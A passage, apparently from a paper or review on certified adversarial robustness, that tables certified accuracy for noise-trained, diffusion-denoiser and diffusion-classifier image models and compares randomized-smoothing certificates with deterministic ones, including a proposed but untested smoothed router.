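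|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-110 | none | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | none | 81 | 75 | 68 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned ViT | ImageNet-21k | 84 | 78 | 70 |
| Diffusion classifier | none | 86 | 81 | 74 |

A deterministic network that comes within a few points of these values could be the better choice in practice, since it needs only one pass per image. The comparison should also account for extra training images. These radii are all small, so the results don't show how the two approaches compare at radii of 1.0 or above.

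Sun and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of certificate by using a smoothed router to choose among deterministically certified networks, each with a different balance between accuracy and robustness. They haven't tested this, and the router would bring back the extra computation for sampling and the small probability of failure.
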